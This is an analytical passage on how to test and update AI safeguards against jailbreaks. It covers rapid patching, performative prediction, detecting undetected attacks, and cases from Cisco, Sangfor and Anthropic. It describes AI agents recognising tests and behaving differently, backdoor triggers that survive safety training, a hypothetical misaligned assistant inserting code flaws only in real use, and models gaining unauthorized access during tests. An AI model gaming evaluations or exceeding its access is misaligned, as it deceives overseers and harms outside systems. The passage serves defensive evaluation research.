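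*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of AI agents could fail in the same way. An agent with tools may come across signs of a test, such as files left by the testing software, unusual response times or obviously fake accounts. Researchers have trained models to behave well until a trigger appears, such as a certain year in the prompt, and this behaviour survived safety training. Researchers can also distinguish test prompts from real ones by measuring an open-weight model's internal activity. Aonzo and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and don't claim that agents are malware.

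They recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. Testers can also use "shadow executions", in which the agent works with realistic systems but the test software stops irreversible actions such as payments. They would treat repeated checks for signs of a test as a warning. Such checks are not conclusive, because an agent may also inspect files or check the time during ordinary work.

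Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to study an AI system that might choose its behaviour to pass a test. In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant before using it for 10,000 tasks. Before the tests, the company puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%, meaning that it would deliberately put security flaws into its code. If a misaligned assistant did this in 1% of tasks regardless of circumstances, passing every test would reduce the odds that it was misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

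A strategic assistant that could recognise tests would behave well in all of them, so passing would not be evidence that it was safe. If it couldn't distinguish tests from real use, its best strategy in the simplest model would be to misbehave in about one task in 1,000. It would then have a 37% chance of passing, and would produce about ten flaws on average if it did. Testing would catch it more often than not, and limit the damage otherwise. But if some clue appeared only in real use, the assistant's best strategy might be to behave well until it saw the clue, in which case more tests would not help.

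The argument doesn't depend on whether an AI system has intentions. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from reproducing quickly, but checked them only during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce quickly at all other times. The models of the coding assistant are deliberately simple. Whether developers can learn to make tests indistinguishable from real use is an empirical question, and AI systems may get better at spotting tests as developers get better at writing them.

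### What the remedies cost

Each remedy addresses a different reaction to testing, so a company may need more than one.

| Remedy | Reaction it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Developers train on the test, or attackers study it | Independent checking, and new attacks to replace old ones |
| Random, unannounced retests | Developers or attackers prepare for a known date | Access and staff throughout the year |
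| Varied test settings | Software recognises one setup | More runs, and careful isolation |
| Rewards for disclosure | Testers keep or sell what they find | Payments, and experts to check reports |

An independent organisation could hold a private test set and publish the methods and results. Outsiders would still have to trust that organisation, but they wouldn't have to rely on the developer's description of its own test. Ozment proposes a similar arrangement for bounties, in which a trusted third party checks reports and holds the reward money.

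Unannounced retests needn't be more frequent than scheduled ones. Suppose a developer makes its classifier stricter for one week in every 13. Testers who run their tests on a known date each quarter may see only the strict version. If they choose a week at random, they have a 92% chance of seeing the normal one. But unannounced retests don't help if the developer can easily recognise the test prompts or accounts.

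Running a test in five settings takes about five times as many attempts, and reporting the worst result tends to overstate the attack success rate. If the true rate is 5% per attempt in every setting and testers make 200 attempts in each, the highest of the five measured rates will average nearly 7%. Testers can correct this bias by repeating the worst setting with new attempts.

Realistic settings can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. Testers who make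 a simulation more realistic therefore also need to verify that it is isolated from real systems.

Rewards for disclosure are probably the cheapest of these remedies to expand, since even a $50,000 payment is small for a leading AI company. Letting researchers publish after a fix would cost the company no money and would make reporting more attractive to people who care more about credit than money. The company would have to accept that attackers might adapt the published work.

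## Measuring safeguards in use while they are being updated

When a company learns of a new attack, it usually patches the safeguard, so test results for the launch version may soon be out of date. The company's process for responding to attacks tends to last longer than any one version. Testers can evaluate this process by measuring how quickly the company finds new attacks, how quickly it patches the safeguard against them, and what gets through in the meantime.

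Lucas likewise advised economists to compare whole policy rules instead of isolated decisions. Attackers, like households and firms, respond to what they expect. Someone who expects a patch within a day has less reason to spend a month developing a jailbreak, and more reason to use a finished one heavily before it stops working. A company that patches faster might face fewer new jailbreaks but more intense misuse right after each one appears.

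For a single new technique, a rough estimate is

successes before the fix = successes per day × (days to find + days to fix)

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, concludes that a secure model has to keep changing after deployment, because an attacker can repeatedly exploit an error that is never fixed. Suppose an image classifier mislabels 2% of ordinary pictures. An attacker submits pictures until one fools it, which takes 50 attempts on average, and then resubmits that picture every time. Over 10,000 attempts, the error rate rises from 2% to about 99.5%. Limiting the error rate under this attack to 5% would require a classifier that mislabels only about one ordinary picture in 10,000.

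Patching limits how often an attacker can reuse a classifier's mistake. Suppose an attacker takes 50 attempts to find each mistake, then reuses it until the company fixes it. If the fix comes after 50 further uses, 51 of every 100 attempts succeed. If it comes after five, 6 of every 55 succeed, or about 11%. The classifier is equally likely to miss a new attack in both cases, so testing only its accuracy would not show the difference.

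### When retraining settles down

A patch also changes which attacks the company will see next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of models that influence the data they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the settings of the model, such as the parameters of a classifier. (In Lucas's equations, θ described people's behaviour.) D(θ) is the distribution of cases that appear once the company deploys θ, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on a case z, for example from letting an attack through or refusing a harmless request. The performative risk is

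PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The model affects this average both by making decisions and by influencing which cases it faces. Replaying old attacks measures only the effect of its decisions.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. When attackers give their best response, the optimal model is the defender's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium. A model is performatively stable if, on the cases that arise from deploying it, no other model would do better. Retraining it on those cases therefore gives the same model back.

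Perdomo and colleagues study a company that repeatedly picks the best model for the data its last model produced. They prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, which limits how far the distribution can shift when the settings change by one unit. The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ. If that ratio is 0.4, at most about 1% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

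Retraining can cycle forever when the condition fails. In one of their examples, applied here to attackers, a company predicts the share of attacks that will use technique A, and its loss is the squared error. Every attacker uses A if the prediction is below one half, and none do otherwise. If the company predicts 1, it sees no attacks with A and changes its prediction to 0. Then every attack uses A, and the company goes back to predicting 1. Its loss is 1 every time, the worst possible, whereas a constant prediction of one half would have a loss of only 0.25.

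Real safeguards probably violate the conditions for convergence. A small change to a classifier can block a popular technique and make thousands of people switch techniques at once, so ε may be large. The losses of large neural networks also aren't strongly convex. Finally, the theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but attackers remember what they have learned, so a company that redeployed last year's classifier would face different attacks than it did last year.

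### Stable but unsafe

Even if retraining settles on a stable model, that model may be a poor safeguard. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal and looks for ways to minimize performative risk directly. A main focus of the field, however, has been when and why algorithms converge to stability, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

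An invented example shows how the two can differ. A service without an identity check gets 100 attacks a week, and half succeed. A check would stop a few more of these attacks, but it would mainly deter attackers, leaving only 20 attacks a week. It would also burden honest users, which the company considers as bad as 15 successful attacks.

| Option | Successful attacks | Burden on honest users | Total cost |
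|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Check, tested on the same 100 attacks | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Check, after attackers respond | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| No check, tested on the remaining 20 attacks | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A company without the check tests it on current attacks, finds that it would raise the cost from 50 to 55, and decides against it. A company that already has the check sees only 20 attacks a week. It assumes that number would stay the same without the check, calculates that removing the check would cut the cost from 23 to 10, and removes it. The attackers then return and the cost rises to 50. Having no check is therefore the only stable choice, although it costs more than twice as much as having one.

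Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. The distance between them is at most 2Lε ÷ γ, where L limits how much the loss can differ between similar cases. The result is little help with a safeguard that works mainly by deterrence, because such a safeguard is meant to make attackers respond strongly.

### Patching from one example

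Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, ran an early experiment on how much a safeguard can learn from a few attacks. They gave five defenses a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The best defense used these imitations, along with harmless requests, to retrain a classifier that checks users' inputs.

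After a single example of each strategy, the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three language models, fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15 for variants that the classifier had not seen. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate averaged 12% when the classifier trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. False refusals barely rose, probably in part because the harmless requests in training and testing came from the same collection.

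A persistent attacker could still succeed after a 15-fold reduction. If a set of variants had originally succeeded half the time, about 3.3% of attempts would still succeed after the patch. Someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a roughly even chance of getting through at least once. The researchers also chose the variants themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what attackers would invent after studying the new classifier. Peng and colleagues raise this possibility and call for more research on it.

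The experiment begins when the company already has an example of the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognize a harmful answer after sending it, perhaps through a slower review. The earlier formula measures how well the fix works but not how long it takes to find the attack. They think rapid response is best suited to harms that require many exchanges with the model, because the company then has time to act. A patch released the next day would not prevent a disaster that a single answer is enough to cause.

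### Updates in live products

Companies also have to avoid breaking their customers' products. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco does this. Its system collects reports of new attacks every night and ranks them for human analysts. Analysts can quickly write a rule that matches the text of a known attack, but a new machine-learning model takes several days to weeks to release. The new model first runs in "shadow mode", where it examines traffic without blocking anything. Cisco then moves customers over gradually and can return them to the old version if something goes wrong. Before promoting a version, Cisco checks false alarms, the share of attacks caught and changes in how often the system flags requests. These checks are sensible, but they don't measure how attackers will respond.

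Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has automated more of the work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated its guardrail, a small model that screens requests and replies, since April 2026. Once staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, AI agents write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples, check them and keep mainly those that are difficult for the current guardrail. They then train a new version on everything kept from this and earlier rounds.

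The new version is deployed only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The score, called F1, combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of blocked requests that are harmful. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without help from staff. It failed twice on the other one, which involved attacks in a language with little training data, so staff took over.

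Some updates also reduced false alarms. The March version caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After the update, the guardrail caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. A company that tracked only successful attacks would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. How much this helps depends on how long the attack went unnoticed. If Sangfor takes ten days to find a technique, the faster process cuts the total time from 11.7–13.8 days to about 11. If it finds the technique in one day, the total falls from 2.7–4.8 days to 2 or less. Customer reports revealed many of the gaps, and the automatic search for new kinds of harm alerts staff only after it finds at least 30 similar conversations. Finding attacks sooner may therefore help more than reducing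 training time further.

Ming and colleagues also tested a rival system, AdaptiveGuard, which retrains only when a detector flags inputs as unusual. Two of the six threats in their comparison were misinformation that read like ordinary text. The detector never flagged it, so the system never adapted, and it scored just 18.8 on one of the two threats. AdaptiveGuard was stable here because it didn't detect its own failures.

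*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defense that searches for newly published jailbreak material and adds it to its knowledge bases without human intervention. It uses popularity as a rough guide to which datasets are worth including. The defense should work well against techniques that spread publicly, but an organised group can keep its best technique private. Attackers might also publish misleading data for such a system to collect. Sangfor keeps human confirmation at the start of each update, partly to make its system harder to poison.

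Testers can include patching in an evaluation before release, but they have to get the timing right. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues updates its models every 24 hours. A paid attacker who found a universal jailbreak could get answers to every test question before the next update, whereas Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice could use only three answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the safeguard during the test whenever an attacker has obtained three answers. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, they can give several variations of each one to different attackers to gather more evidence about how well patching works.

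### Updates that learn their own test

Automated updating makes it easy to improve a test score without improving the safeguard much. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a system that designs harnesses for AI agents. A harness is the software around the model that controls what it reads and which actions it may take. A language model proposes a harness, the system tests it on a set of tasks and attacks, and the failures guide the next proposal. The system also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, so that a harness can't score well by refusing everything.

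Before testing, a separate model reviews each proposal without seeing the test cases. It looks for rules that an attacker could evade by renaming a file or rewording an instruction, and sends those rules back for revision. Li and colleagues then evaluate the finished harnesses on tasks that were not used in the search. The table gives averages over five models and three kinds of work. The attack figures are the share of attack tasks in which the attack succeeded.

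| Measure | Without a harness | With the new harness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from users | 50.9% | 12.6% |
| Prompt injections | 40.4% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 83.1% | 79.8% |

When the researchers removed the reviewer, the system chose harnesses that did as well or better on the tasks used in the search. But as Goodhart's law predicts, these harnesses did worse on new tasks, where their score (the share of ordinary tasks completed minus the attack success rate) was 19.5 points lower on average. Their code also contained more than twice as many rules tied to specific words in the benchmark.

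The researchers also ran an adaptive attacker against one finished harness in a different benchmark. The attacker succeeded on 10.7% of tasks with the original attack and 17.9% after 16 attempts. That is a good result for this attack budget, but some harnesses were weaker than the average. One still let through 74.3% of harmful requests involving files, compared with 94.3% without a harness.

Cunningham and colleagues report a similar lesson from Anthropic's classifiers. Automated tests helped the team develop new versions quickly, but relying on them alone can lead to overfitting, so the team also recommends regular attacks by people. The team found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks too, so an update can weaken the whole system even if the new classifier is better.

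A company can guard against both overfitting and changes in attacks by testing each update on attacks that appear later. For example, it could save a copy of March's safeguard and run it on attacks that first appeared in April. Brückner and Scheffer tested their spam filters on later mail for a similar reason. The company would then know how quickly its updates go out of date, but not whether March's update caused April's attacks.

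### Measuring the effect of an update

To learn whether an update reduced harm, a company needs to know what would have happened without it. Cisco's shadow mode can provide part of this information. Attackers can't notice a safeguard that blocks nothing, so shadow results show how the new version handles attacks chosen under the old one. Attackers can respond once the company turns on blocking. If the company can count successful attacks reliably, it can then compare the actual rate with the rate it forecast from shadow mode.

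Ordinary drift could also explain that difference. A company can account for drift by releasing the update to randomly chosen customers first and comparing them with the rest during the same weeks. It could also randomly assign accounts to several blocking thresholds to estimate how the number of attacks changes with strictness. If the current threshold is the most permissive one in the experiment, nobody receives a weaker safeguard than before.

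Such experiments assume that the safeguard on one account doesn't affect what happens on another. Statisticians use the term "interference" for violations of this assumption. Attackers cause interference whenever they open new accounts or share what they have learned.

Suppose 200 attackers start with one account each. Attackers whose accounts have the current safeguard each succeed once. The stricter version blocks every attack from accounts that have it, but half of the blocked attackers open new accounts until they get one with the current version, and then succeed once.

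| Share of attackers first given the stricter version | Successes on the current version | Successes per attacker first given the current version | Successes on the stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190 | 1.06 | 0 |
| 50% | 150 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 110 | 5.50 | 0 |

At the 50% stage, total successes have fallen from 200 to 150, so the stricter version has prevented half a success for each of the 100 attackers who received it. A simple comparison overstates this effect as 1.5 successes per attacker. The experiment also can't show what will happen when everyone has the stricter version. The attackers who changed accounts might then give up, or they might look for a new technique.

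The growing difference is at least a warning. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) presents tests for such patterns as a company extends a change to more users. The tests remain valid even if the company doesn't know how users affect each other. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2017) compares estimates that should agree if users don't affect each other, and illustrates the method with an experiment at LinkedIn.

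A company can reduce interference by assigning groups of accounts, rather than single accounts, to the old or updated safeguard. A group could be all accounts that share a payment card or belong to the same organisation. This should work better for a guardrail that protects many businesses than for a public chatbot, because someone who wants to misuse one bank's assistant gains little if another bank still has the older guardrail. Grouping wouldn't stop attackers in different groups from sharing methods online.

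### Attacks that nobody detects

All these comparisons depend on counting attacks, but a company can count only those it detects. Since

attacks = detections ÷ detection rate

a fall in detections can mean that there are fewer attacks or that the company is missing more of them.

Suppose a company detects 50 attacks in the month before an update and 20 in the month after. This looks like a 60% improvement. But if attackers have changed technique and the detection rate has fallen from 50% to 10%, the number of attacks has doubled:

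before: 50 ÷ 0.50 = 100

after: 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200

Undetected attacks have risen from 50 to 180. Some of these may have failed for other reasons, so the company still doesn't know how many succeeded. If it retrains only on the 20 attacks it caught, it may improve its defenses against the wrong techniques.

Planted attacks can help estimate the detection rate. Testers send known attacks through ordinary-looking accounts without telling the monitoring team, then count how many the team finds. If the team finds 20 of 200, the estimated detection rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. At the rates in that interval, the 20 real detections in the example would correspond to roughly 130 to 300 attacks, not counting random variation in the number of real detections.

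The interval doesn't account for real attackers using techniques the testers don't know. If monitoring finds 10% of planted attacks but only 5% of real ones, testers who find 20 real attacks will estimate that there were 200 when there were 400. Testers should therefore keep adding newly discovered techniques to the planted set and report the detection rate for each technique.

A company can also estimate the total number of attacks by using two detectors that work in different ways. If one finds 20 attacks, the other finds 30, and 6 appear on both lists, the usual estimate is 20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100 attacks. This assumes that the detectors find attacks independently. If both tend to catch the same easy attacks, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

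Better detectors create the opposite problem by making attacks seem to increase. To avoid mistaking a change in the detector for a change in attackers' behaviour, the company can run the same detector on stored traffic from before and after the update. Once it discovers a new technique, it can also search old traffic for the technique's first use and measure how long the weakness was open. It can look back only as far as it keeps records, which for Fable 5 is normally 30 days.

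Outsiders need several of these figures to judge an update rule. Sangfor has released test sets for new threats, scores for successive versions, the number of threats it handled, and how long updates took. Ming and colleagues' main results don't include attack volumes before and after each update, so readers can't tell whether attacks decreased. Cisco's platform stores much of the necessary data, including human labels and the responses of different guardrail versions, but Swanda and colleagues describe the process without giving attack counts. Anthropic's figure for how often Fable 5's safeguards intervened at launch combines attacks with false alarms.

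A more useful publication would give, for each version, the dates of use, the number of detected attacks, the share of planted attacks that monitoring found, and the false refusal rate. It would also give the time between the first known use of each new technique and its fix. Companies could publish these figures as quarterly totals, after a delay, without describing how the jailbreaks worked.
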